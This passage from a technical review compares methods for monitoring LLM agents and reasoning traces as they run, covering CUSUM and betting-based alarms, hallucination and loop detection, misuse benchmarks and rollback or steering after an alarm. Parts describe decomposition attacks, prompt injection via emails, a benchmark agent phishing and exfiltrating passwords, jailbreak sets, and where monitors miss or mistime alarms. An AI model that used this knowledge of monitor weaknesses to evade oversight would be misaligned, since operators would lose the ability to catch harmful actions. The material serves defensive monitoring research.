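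Measuring delay in steps rather than as a fraction of the trace can reverse the ranking of two monitors. For example, suppose one failing trace has 4 steps and another has 40. A monitor that flags them at steps 1 and 40 has an average delay of 63% of the trace, or 20.5 steps. A monitor that flags them at steps 4 and 16 has an average delay of 70%, or 10 steps. The second monitor has a longer delay as a fraction of the trace but saves far more tokens.

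The methods may also really differ. E-valuator trains a separate classifier for every step, and few traces last long enough to train the later ones, so those classifiers may produce extreme ratios even for successful traces. Since e-valuator uses one threshold for all steps, the extreme late values would raise it and make early alarms less likely. This effect would depend on the verifier and the spread of trace lengths, which could help explain why the two studies disagree.

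A fair comparison would run both monitors on the same traces with the same signal, and adjust them to flag the same share of healthy test traces. It would report the share of all failing traces flagged at or before each step, so that missed failures count. Comparing delays only on traces that both monitors catch would separate detection speed from detection power, and the tokens saved would show the practical benefit. None of these figures shows how soon an alarm follows the actual mistake, because that requires annotating where the mistake begins.

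### Rules that a person can read

A learned likelihood ratio gives an operator little idea of why a trace was flagged. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, instead learn a short list of rules about an agent's behaviour. Each rule combines simple conditions with "and", such as "the agent repeats an earlier action" and "the tool returns an error". At each step, the monitor fires if any rule holds. One firing is weak evidence, since successful agents also repeat themselves and run into errors, so a gambler bets on how often the monitor fires. Her wealth at each step is multiplied by

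e^(λXₜ) / (1 − p + p e^λ),

where Xₜ is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 otherwise, λ sets the size of the bet, and p is a reference firing rate. The bet is fair if the monitor fires with probability p at each healthy step, and the system stops the run when her wealth reaches 1/alpha.

They tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, with an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model as the agent. A language model helped propose conditions, which they expanded into a pool of 5,356. They then used 180 training runs to search for rules that fire much more persistently in failing runs than in healthy ones. They chose seven rules with a total of ten conditions, which cover repeated failed actions, tool errors, and editing and testing activity.

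The rules fire often even in healthy runs. In 31 of the 34 healthy training runs, the running share of steps on which the monitor fired never exceeded 68% during the monitoring window, which started at step 50. In 59 of the 146 failing runs, the share never fell below 88%. Chen and colleagues set p to the midpoint, 78%, and λ to 0.328. Each firing then multiplies the wealth by 1.07, and each step without a firing multiplies it by 0.77. With alpha at 1%, a run needs at least 73 steps to trigger an alarm, even if the monitor fires at every step. At a firing rate of 88%, it takes about 190 steps.

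On the 120 test runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 healthy ones:

| | No early stopping | Learn then Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved | – | 34.46% |
| Runs completed | 120 | 88 |
| Issues solved | 22 | 19 |
| Share of completed runs that solved the issue | 18.33% | 21.59% |

A larger share of completed runs succeeded, but the agent solved fewer issues. Because 82% of the runs were failing anyway, stopping 32 at random would also have stopped mostly failing runs. Random stopping would have ended three or fewer healthy runs about 10% of the time, so this test is only weak evidence that the rules distinguish failing runs from healthy ones.

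The monitor stopped 27% of runs but saved more than 27% of the tokens, even though it let each of those runs continue for at least 73 steps. The stopped runs must therefore have been unusually long, and a simple limit on the number of steps might achieve much the same. Chen and colleagues mention such limits as common practice, but their main results compare the monitor only with no early stopping.

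The false-alarm rate was 13.64% on the test runs, compared with 2.94% on the training runs. With only 22 healthy test runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The alpha of 1% limits only the false alarms that arise by chance in the betting, assuming that p is a valid limit for healthy runs. The learning step separately allowed 10% of healthy runs to exceed its limit, and more may do so on new data. A computer-checked proof bounds the total false-alarm rate even though the same runs are used for learning and calibration. But with 34 healthy training runs, the simplified form of that bound is at least 34% at 90% confidence, even if swapping some of the training runs had no effect on the learned rules. The method needs many more healthy runs before its guarantee becomes useful.

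### Learning when the evidence appears

Labelling every step of a failing trace as "failing" also causes problems in training, because many steps are sound. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to read completed failures and rate how relevant each turn was to the outcome. The failures came from three sets of dialogues and two agent benchmarks, AppWorld (using apps through code) and ALFWorld (household tasks in a text environment). Only 5% to 11% of turns received a high rating, and the first of these came on average 59% to 84% of the way through. This suggests that a monitor that catches most failures will have to catch many of them late, although the ratings depend on hindsight and don't rule out subtler warning signs earlier.

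Baidya and colleagues train a model using only outcome labels. It gives each turn a risk score and a weight for how much the turn matters, and learns both by predicting the outcome from the weighted average of the scores. The weights depend on the whole trace, so a second model learns to estimate them from the turns seen so far. The monitor combines the largest weighted scores with the output of an ordinary predictor trained on every partial trace. With the same threshold rule, the monitor raised the best accuracy by 11 to 12 points on customer-support and appointment-booking dialogues, but by only about two points on each agent benchmark.

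Their results also support simple thresholds. On a single score combining accuracy and earliness, a plain threshold on the predicted failure probability beat two more elaborate stopping methods on all five datasets. One of those methods, FIRMBOUND, builds on Wald's test and computes a different threshold for each step. Their own learned stopping policy beat the plain threshold on all five too. On the agent benchmarks, though, it lost most of its lead when it received only the failure probability and the elapsed time, so it gained more there from extra information than from better timing. Like Schirmer and colleagues, they measure earliness only on flagged traces, but they also check that the improvement does not come from flagging fewer failures.

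The monitor runs on a 0.6-billion-parameter text encoder. Baidya and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked for a failure probability at every turn. The best of these was more accurate on ALFWorld when earliness was ignored (96.6% against 94.3%), but the small monitor traded off accuracy and earliness better on all five datasets. Each check by GPT-5.2 cost one to three cents and took three to four seconds, while the small monitor was at least 1,100 times cheaper and 31 times faster. The monitor needs labelled past traces, and Baidya and colleagues have not tested it on agents it was not trained on. It also has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, although an operator could add one by calibrating the threshold on healthy traces.

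### Signals from inside the model and from its text

The signals that require the least computation come from the model being monitored, but they vary greatly in quality. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process reward model's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, all four monitors lost almost half of their power near a 30% false-alarm target, so changing the stopping rule did not make up for the weaker signal. Measures that use the whole probability distribution over the next token did no better.

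Probes can use information that a model's token probabilities don't contain, but they have to work on traces unlike their training data. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, compared three kinds of probe with GPT-5.2 reading the chain of thought and with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The nine tasks are about the model's behaviour, and none involves predicting a wrong answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about failure detection. For seven of the tasks, the score is the share of positive cases identified multiplied by the share of negative cases identified, so random guessing gets 0.25.

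Probes did far better than GPT-5.2 at predicting whether a Qwen model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Even when trained on other subjects and tested on mathematics, they reached AUROCs above 0.90. GPT-5.2 scored below chance in that setting because it answered "yes" for at least 93% of the traces, when only half were positive. The test set had just 58 examples, but the gap is large enough that the small sample matters little. Ivanova and colleagues tried several prompts without removing the bias toward "yes", though they don't rule out that another text-reading monitor could do the task.

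The results were more mixed when the task was to detect whether a model had relied on a hint attributed to a Stanford professor:

| Method | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 was best on familiar questions, and the attention probe, which learns which tokens to focus on, was best on unfamiliar ones, though there were only 20 of these. On a related task, detecting whether a model was just agreeing with the user, both probes and GPT-5.2 fell to about chance on unfamiliar data, and word frequencies held up best. On six of the nine tasks, the best method that did not use GPT-5.2 beat the best one that did, but no single method was consistently best.

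Much of the loss on unfamiliar data came from the thresholds. In a task that involved predicting the confidence a model would later report, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.6 on new subjects but a score close to zero. It still ranked the traces slightly better than chance, but its old threshold put almost all of them on the same side. The probe that Xie, Wang and colleagues tested for unanswerable questions had a similar problem. Recalibrating on healthy traces from the new subject would restore the false-alarm rate. The remaining power would depend on how well the signal still ranked the traces, and an operator would also need some labelled failures from the new subject to measure that.

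## Experiments on how soon an alarm comes after, or before, a failure begins

Measuring how soon an alarm follows a mistake requires traces annotated with where the mistake begins. Most of the evidence comes from hallucinated passages and repetitive loops, two faults whose beginnings are fairly easy to mark.

### Catching a hallucination as it begins

Itkin ran several detectors on 2,700 outputs from RAGTruth, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination. The detectors received 33 features per token. Some describe the text, some are log-probabilities from the model that wrote it, and others come from a model that judges whether one passage follows from another. Itkin set each threshold so that false alarms would come 100 tokens apart on average, which is an average run length (ARL) of 100.

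| Detector | Average delay on caught onsets | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, while the two classifiers score each token separately. Going from the linear classifier to the recurrent network with CUSUM shortens the delay by 19.3 tokens, which Itkin breaks into three steps. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees shortens it by 12.9 tokens, feeding the trees' scores into CUSUM by another 4.5, and switching from the trees to the recurrent network by only 1.9 more, which could be chance. So about two thirds of the reduction comes from scoring each token better, and about a quarter from accumulating evidence. Accumulation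 can't make up for a poor score, however. A CUSUM that treated the 33 features as independent normal variables had a delay of about 41 tokens, longer than that of the linear classifier without accumulation.

These delays cover only the onsets that a detector caught, and the fastest detector caught the fewest. Counting each miss as a delay that lasts until the end of the output raises the average to between 56 and 66 tokens, about half the length of a typical output. An ARL of 100 also allows many false alarms. If they came at a constant rate, a detector would flag about 70% of healthy outputs of typical length.

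The catch rate is low partly because Itkin counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. A higher threshold prevents some of these early alarms, so the detector can still catch the real onset later. This is why the share of onsets caught by the recurrent network with CUSUM rises from 19% to 32% as the ARL rises from 50 to 200, even though a higher threshold can't make a detector raise an alarm on more outputs. If false alarms came at a constant rate, an ARL of 100 would mean that 39% of outputs had already triggered one by token 50.

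Even the fastest detector took almost nine times as long as the minimum of 1.3 tokens given by Lorden's formula. The network's score keeps only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 nats of information per token. According to Itkin's analysis, most of the loss occurs when the network compresses 33 features into one score, and CUSUM itself loses little. Itkin also had a model generate its outputs five more times and added features measuring how far the new versions contradicted the original. These features added an estimated 0.83 nats per token, but the retrained detector was no better. One reason may be that this kind of CUSUM responds mainly to shifts in the features' averages, which account for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. Most of the rest reflects a change in how widely the features vary.

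The minimum of 1.3 tokens is an estimate based on the same independent normal model of the features that worked so badly in the CUSUM. An estimate without that model gives 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens. Some features average over several tokens, so successive readings overlap and carry less new evidence than the formula assumes, which raises the minimum further. But the formula can overstate the minimum unless false alarms are very rare, as it did in the earlier probe example. The gap between these detectors and the best possible one is probably large, but its size is uncertain.

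### Why AUROC cannot show when an alarm comes

De Negri and colleagues designed a protocol called PREWARN to measure timing directly. It sets a monitor's threshold on validation data so that the monitor flags at most a chosen share of healthy responses. With that threshold fixed, it compares when the first alarm occurs in a test response with the annotated start of the failure. They applied it to repetition loops in instruction-tuned versions of Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test data.

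The rule that flags a response only when it reaches the token limit has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, but its median alarm comes roughly 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the failure begins.

AUROC does not measure when an alarm comes, because it uses only the highest token score in each response, regardless of where that token is. De Negri and colleagues showed this by altering the scores of a probe on Apertus that had an AUROC of 0.9991. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the probe's first alarm came before the onset in 43% of the loops it flagged. Shuffling the scores within each response raised that to 96%, and deleting all but the highest score lowered it to 2%. The AUROC stayed the same in both cases. Both alterations require the complete response, so they could not be used in a live monitor.

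AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing between real probes. De Negri and colleagues trained probes in 27 ways and measured each one's warning coverage, which is the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that it flags. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The probes' ranking by warning coverage on test data agreed only weakly with their ranking by AUROC on validation data (τ = 0.33), but closely with their ranking by warning coverage on validation data (τ = 0.94).

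### Warnings before a loop

The simpler of De Negri and colleagues' two types of probe reads the model's own activations at one layer. They trained it to fire from 256 tokens before the onset of a loop onwards. The first two columns below give the share of flagged loops where the first alarm came before the onset, for the probe and for random alarms, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. The other columns give the median position of the first alarm at three false-alarm limits, in tokens from the onset, with negative numbers for alarms that came before it.

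| Model | Probe, before onset | Random, before onset | Median, 1% limit | Median, 5% limit | Median, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 25% | +38 | −172 | −253 |
| Llama | 59% | 34% | +250 | −137 | −368 |
| Mistral | 26% | 17% | +300 | +108 | +57 |

At the 5% false-alarm limit, the probe usually raises an alarm before a loop begins on Apertus and Llama, but on Mistral it mostly detects loops that have already begun. At the 1% limit, the median alarm comes after the loop begins on all three models.

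The other type, the adapted probe, also trains small additions to the layers below it, so it needs a second pass through those layers. At the 5% limit, its median alarm came 232 tokens before the onset on Apertus, 182 before on Llama and 44 after on Mistral. It flagged more than twice as much of the warning window as the simpler probe, but many of the extra flags came more than a thousand tokens before the onset. On Apertus, these early flags suggest that the probe detects responses that will eventually loop, not just loops that are about to start. On Llama, the probe also flagged healthy responses more often the longer they ran, so it may partly be measuring length.

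Random alarms that flag 5% of healthy responses flag 29% to 35% of looping ones, simply because looping responses are much longer. De Negri and colleagues therefore use random alarms as a reference. Alarms based on repetition or on the model's confidence gave warning little more often than random alarms, and some did so less often.

In this experiment, only 3.2% of Apertus's test responses looped. Out of 1,000 test responses, the simpler probe would flag all 32 that loop, 21 of them before the loop starts, and about 54 healthy ones. Stopping every flagged response would therefore stop more healthy responses than looping ones. On Llama, where 7.8% of responses loop, most alarms would be correct.

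The simpler probe warned less often on prompts from two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training. Its first alarm came before the onset in only 20% of flagged loops on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The old threshold was in effect much stricter on these prompts, flagging only about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% limit, so the probe's signal may not have weakened. On familiar prompts, the 1% limit gave similarly low shares of 18% and 8%. Recalibrating on the new prompts might restore much of the warning time. The adapted probe warned more often on the new prompts than on familiar ones for Apertus and Mistral, and slightly less often for Llama, though its Mistral results varied widely between training runs.

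### CUSUM on the hidden states of reasoning models

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM to predict loops in reasoning models. They wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long divisions to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The method predicts loops that repeat whole sentences, but not loops that repeat digits. Before a model repeats its sentences word for word, it often returns to the same ideas in different words and begins many sentences with "But" or "Wait".

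The monitor averages the last layer's activations over each sentence, and a linear classifier turns the average into a score. CUSUM subtracts a reference value from each score and adds up the results. The monitor raises an alarm once the sum has stayed above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight models, it raised an alarm before the repetition began in 64% to 76% of looping traces, but it also flagged 24% to 34% of normal ones. The successful alarms came 1,306 to 1,872 tokens before the repetition on average. When one sentence above the threshold was enough to raise an alarm, the monitor flagged 72% to 86% of looping traces before the repetition began, but also 40% to 62% of normal ones.

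The false-alarm rates are surprisingly high. Duan and colleagues say they set the threshold at one to two times the highest sum they observed in 50 normal traces. If new normal traces resembled those 50, at most about 2% should exceed the threshold. The test traces may have differed from the calibration traces, perhaps in length.

The choice of reference value would make such a difference more harmful. Duan and colleagues subtract the average score of normal traces, so normal text scores zero on average, whereas CUSUM requires an average below zero. The sum then wanders, and the ARL grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. A slightly larger reference value might have reduced false alarms considerably while shortening the warning time somewhat.

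The test sets also make the alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. Duan and colleagues tested each model on a balanced set of at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the monitor raised an early alarm on 76% of looping traces and a false alarm on 28% of normal ones. On a balanced set, correct early alarms would outnumber false ones by almost three to one. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, only 6.25% of the same model's traces fell into sentence loops. At those rates, 1,000 such traces would produce about 48 correct early alarms and 260 false ones. For Qwen3-8B, where 1.5% of traces looped, there would be about 10 correct early alarms and 295 false ones.

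The monitor may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary questions than on problems designed to provoke loops. But its false-alarm rate on the DeepSeek model would have to fall from 28% to about 5% for half of its alarms to be correct.

The lead of more than 1,300 tokens that Duan and colleagues report is not comparable with PREWARN's 137 to 232. Duan and colleagues accept far more false alarms and average only over successful warnings, while PREWARN's median includes late alarms. The studies also define the onset differently. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the first cycle, before anything has repeated, while Duan and colleagues place it where the repetition starts. If a model begins a 300-token passage at token 2,000 and starts repeating it at token 2,300, an alarm at token 2,100 is 100 tokens late by the first definition and 200 tokens early by the second.

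### Is an alarm before the onset a warning or a false alarm?

Classical change detection treats any alarm before the onset as false, because nothing has changed yet. In a language model's output, earlier text may already contain signs of the coming failure, and papers score these early alarms differently. Itkin treats one as a miss and assigns it the longest possible delay. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on monitoring long dialogues for drift, counts it as a false alarm. De Negri and colleagues credit it as a warning. Duan and colleagues count only alarms before the onset as successes.

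Studies of harmful-text monitors have their own rules for scoring an alarm, based on when it comes relative to the first unsafe sentence. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues accept any alarm raised by the end of that sentence. According to De Negri and colleagues, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts an alarm as a hit only if it falls inside the sentence.

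The table applies each rule to an example trace of 1,000 tokens, in which the failure begins at token 400 and the first faulty sentence ends at token 430. It covers two monitors, one that first raises an alarm at token 250 and one at token 420.

| Rule | First alarm at token 250 | First alarm at token 420 |
|---|---|---|
| Itkin | Miss, charged as a 600-token delay | Caught after 20 tokens |
| *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* | False alarm | Caught |
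| De Negri and colleagues | Warning, 150 tokens ahead | Detection, 20 tokens late |
| Duan and colleagues | Success, 150 tokens ahead | No credit |
| Kavumba and colleagues | On time | On time |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | No credit | Hit |

If a failure begins at token 400, Itkin's rule gives a worse score to an alarm at token 250 than to one at token 990, which is 590 tokens late. That makes little sense if the monitor is meant to stop bad text from reaching a user. But De Negri and colleagues' rule would credit an alarm at token 3 as a warning 397 tokens ahead, even though it would almost certainly be luck.

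A fair score has to allow for alarms that precede a failure only by chance. One way is to compare failing traces with normal ones over the same stretch of tokens. For the DeepSeek model in Duan and colleagues' experiment, 76% of looping traces triggered an alarm before the loop began, and 28% of normal traces triggered one at some point. If unrelated alarms are equally common in both groups, more than a third of the apparent successes could be due to chance.

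The right score also depends on what the operator does with the alarm. If the operator aborts or resamples, an alarm at token 250 on a trace that would have failed is useful and saves more tokens than a later one. A reviewer who opens the same trace at that point may find nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm. If the alarm triggers a block on a user's account, the user is blocked for something that has not happened.

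An evaluator could judge alarms without marking an onset by adapting the way Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor. They have four language models each write four continuations of a partial response, and a safety model scores all 16. The average score estimates how likely the response is to turn harmful, and they train the monitor to predict it. An evaluator could sample continuations from the point where an alarm was raised. If 14 of 16 continuations from token 250 fail, an alarm there was justified, even if the original trace recovered. An alarm was probably luck if only one continuation fails, whether or not the original trace went wrong later. This would take far more computation than marking an onset, and for reasoning traces the monitored model itself should write the continuations.

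Kavumba and colleagues' largest monitor raised an alarm on time for 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses, late for 2.5% and never for 4.9%. We can learn little about early warning from these results, because in 91% of the examples the first unsafe sentence is the first sentence of the response, so there was almost no earlier text in which to give a warning.

### How far loops and hallucinations can stand in for harmful intent

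People can usually agree on which token starts a loop, but a harmful plan may have no such clear starting point. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe an agent that drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the victims' passwords, and only at message 67 does it commit to passing the stolen data to the attacker. The paper therefore replaces the single onset with a window that runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. An alarm before or after the window gets no credit.

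Their benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a *prompt injection*, the harmful instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. Here are results for four monitors on decomposition attacks, with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts:

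| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Attacks flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Agent's current action, given the conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model extracts as suspicious | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| Agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC is the worst at timing. PREWARN found the same problem with loops. Even these timing figures are somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the share inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average.

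Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, and many of them may not be mistakes. When Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, they often found the agent preparing for the harm but not yet causing it, and only one flag came when the conversation contained nothing harmful. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points, so how well a monitor seems to locate harm depends heavily on where the harm is labeled as beginning.

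Those labels are less certain than the labels for loops. A language model marked the first harmful commitment in each decomposition attack. When another model independently labelled 40 of the transcripts, the two chose the same message in 27 of them, or 67.5%. In the loop experiment, human reviewers kept the exact token that Claude had marked in 74% to 92% of cases, even though a response has far more tokens than a conversation has messages. The reviewers could see Claude's answer first, so this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the loop labels. People may also disagree about whether something is harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds a "controversial" category for cases where the answer depends on the policy, and safety models that match one benchmark's policy can be much too strict for another's.

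Prompt injection is closer to the change-point model, because everything before the injected instruction is harmless by construction. The monitor that judged the agent's current action raised its first flag inside the window in 95% of these attacks, even though the window was typically only two messages long. Results on loops and hallucinations seem more relevant to such sudden switches than to decomposition attacks, where the user has a harmful goal from the start and the evidence builds gradually.

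The delays measured on loops are probably too optimistic, even for sudden switches. A loop continues until the token limit, so the monitor keeps receiving evidence, and a late alarm still saves tokens. But an agent can leak data in one message, and a later alarm can't undo that. Loops also aren't disguised, whereas someone with a harmful goal may try to make each step look ordinary. Pramod and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't measure robustness to a deliberate adversary either.

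A user can also intend harm when the agent does none. Pramod and colleagues built transcripts in which the agent recognises a harmful request and refuses it. When the refusal came where the agent would otherwise have made its first harmful commitment, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful, but an operator who wants to find malicious users might count them as correct.

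## Experiments on resampling, redirecting or escalating after an alarm

The same monitor needs a different threshold for each action, because a false alarm does much less harm when the model tries again than when the monitor aborts the trace or calls in a person.

### How the action changes the threshold

Suppose 10% of traces fail, and the monitor misses 20% of failures and flags 5% of healthy traces. If the model retries until an attempt passes the monitor, each attempt has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 of being healthy and passing, and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of failing and passing. Failures then make up 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%, of accepted answers, and a task takes 1/0.875, or about 1.14, attempts on average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same formula as a limit on accuracy and shows that more attempts cannot raise this limit unless the check improves.

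With a looser threshold that flags 20% of healthy traces, misses fall to 5%, assuming the signal is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of trace. The table compares the two settings over 1,000 tasks.

| Action and result | 5% of healthy traces flagged | 20% of healthy traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abort: right answers delivered | 855 | 720 |
| Abort: wrong answers delivered | 20 | 5 |
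| Retry: wrong answers delivered | 23 | 7 |
| Retry: attempts used | 1,143 | 1,379 |
| Review: traces reviewed | 125 | 275 |
| Review: failures nobody sees | 20 | 5 |

With aborts, the looser threshold stops 15 more wrong answers but also 135 more right ones, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer is at least nine times as bad as no answer. With retries, it removes 16 wrong answers for 236 extra attempts, which is often worthwhile. With human review, finding 15 more failures takes 150 more reviews. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* reports the same pattern in its software-repair experiment, with a 5% limit for aborting and 25% for restarting.

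For escalation to a stronger model, Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold from the costs. Once the weaker model has finished, the system should escalate if the estimated probability that its answer is right is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the probability that the stronger model would be right, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the cost of a wrong answer. If q is 0.9 and escalating costs 15% as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.75. If it costs 60% as much, the threshold falls to 0.30.

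### When retries fail for the same reason

The retry calculation assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that the model can never solve 5% of tasks, which account for half of the failures, and that the other failures occur at random on the remaining tasks. On an impossible task, the model keeps producing wrong answers until the monitor misses one, which takes five attempts on average. Retrying then leaves a failure rate of 6.1% instead of 2.3%, and takes an average of 1.29 attempts per task. If every failure came from an impossible task, the failure rate would stay at 10% despite retrying.

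Repeated alarms help to identify these tasks. An impossible task triggers an alarm on 80% of attempts and any other task on about 9%, so each alarm multiplies the odds that the task is impossible by about nine. The probability rises from 5% to 32% after one alarm, 81% after two and 97% after three. This works like Wald's test, with whole attempts in place of steps. If the stronger check always gets the answer right, the choices are:

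| Policy | Wrong answers | Tasks escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Retry until one passes | 6.1% | 0% |
| Escalate after the second alarm | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Escalate after the first alarm | 2.0% | 12.5% |

One retry before escalating gives most of the benefit for a third of the escalations.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same problem in code generation, where models wrote programs repeatedly and human-written unit tests checked them. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to contain a subtle bug. When wrong programs were penalized, extra attempts quickly stopped helping and could make the result worse.

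Checking the same answer repeatedly has a similar limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40% of a model's answers are right. A single check accepts 90% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones, so 56% of accepted answers are right. But for 60% of the wrong answers, each check has a 75% chance of accepting the answer. A majority vote over many checks accepts all of these, and only 50% of accepted answers are then right.

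### Rolling back and decoding again

Restarting from the beginning discards correct work along with the mistake. In July 2026, *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* tested MGT-B, a controller that goes back only part of the way, on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model quantised to 4 bits, which means its weights were stored with less precision.

Every 32 tokens, MGT-B scores the last 64 tokens. The score combines entropy, how improbable the chosen tokens were, repeated phrases, rising confidence on those phrases and sudden shifts in entropy. MGT-B calculates q, roughly the share of reference windows from the same part of a trace that score at least as high. It converts q into a betting factor, the average of γq^(γ−1) for γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The factor is 5.4 when q is 1% and 0.56 when q is 50%. MGT-B adds the factor's logarithm to a sum that resets as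 in CUSUM. With the threshold of 11.4 used for MATH-500, seven successive windows with q at 1% trigger an alarm.

After an alarm, MGT-B finds where the sum last reset and goes back another 64 tokens. It restores the text, the model's cache and its own state to that point. The model then continues at a lower temperature, which makes its choices less random, while MGT-B penalizes repeated tokens and blocks suspect phrases. MGT-B can roll back up to three times per trace.

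The researchers claim no theoretical guarantee on the false-alarm rate, because the windows overlap and they have not proved that the bets are fair. If the bets were fair, at most about 0.15% of healthy traces of average length would trigger a false alarm, but the rate in their small development sample was 4.84%.

On MATH-500, with three runs of each problem, accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.47 to 2.80 points. MGT-B used 5.14% more tokens, including those it deleted. It intervened in 339 of the 1,500 traces, which corrected 53 wrong answers, spoiled 28 right ones and left the other 258 verdicts unchanged. Random interventions gave no gain, though there were fewer than half as many of them. The researchers compared some variants on the first run only:

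| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.2% | 4,333 |
| MGT-B | 56.2% | 4,519 |
| MGT-B, always going back 1,024 tokens | 56.8% | 4,552 |
| Rollback without changed decoding settings | 54.0% | 4,629 |
| Majority vote over five attempts | 70.0% | 21,868 |

A one-point difference is only five problems, so the first four rows are hard to rank. They provide no evidence that choosing the rollback point from the CUSUM reset works better than going back a fixed distance. Self-consistency, which votes over several attempts, improved accuracy far more but used almost five times as many tokens as MGT-B.

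The gain did not carry over to Omni-MATH, a harder set, where accuracy was 16.67% without intervention and 16.60% with it. The researchers had raised the threshold to 47.7, and MGT-B intervened in only 4.6% of traces. They suggest that the model's errors on this set may come from a lack of ability rather than repetition or drift. The calibration may also have contributed, because it used 299 of the 300 development traces. Most of those must have been failing at this level of accuracy, so the calibration probably limited alarms on failing traces as well as healthy ones.

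A controller can also change the rollback point when the first one doesn't work. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) checks generated code after each statement and normally returns to the line with the error. After more than two consecutive failures at the same place, it returns to the statement containing the most uncertain token. It acts on each failed check, without a sequential test. The MGT-B paper proposes escalating to self-consistency or a larger model after repeated alarms, but does not test this.

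### Redirecting the model with a short phrase

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, which uses a safety model to score the trace after each reasoning step, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is below zero, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and then samples new candidates for the step. It applies the threshold to each step separately, so it doesn't accumulate evidence across steps, and it has no guarantee on errors over a whole trace.

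They tested it on six open models that reason about text and images, using four sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An attack counted as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in either the reasoning or the answer. On one set, SafeThink cut the success rate against LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%. On another, the rate against R1-Onevision fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. The paper also compares averages with two simpler defences, including accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images:

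| Defence | Attack success | MathVista accuracy | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% | 7.6 s |
| No reasoning | 31.1% | 54.4% | 4.6 s |
| Fixed safety phrase at the start | 31.8% | 60.9% | 7.3 s |
| SafeThink | 5.3% | 63.5% | 7.9 s |

Resampling without the phrase was not enough, as even the safest of 20 new candidates for the next step scored below the threshold on average. With the phrase, two candidates were enough. The wording also mattered, since "Wait, think again" did not raise the score above the threshold. Intervening in only the first one to three steps was usually sufficient, probably because the model forms its plan early.

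A false alarm adds only a few words and some extra sampling, so a loose threshold is acceptable here. However, MathVista contains ordinary mathematics, so it provides little evidence about whether the phrase would make a model refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The phrase was also selected using examples from the same four sets of jailbreaks, so it may work less well on new attacks.

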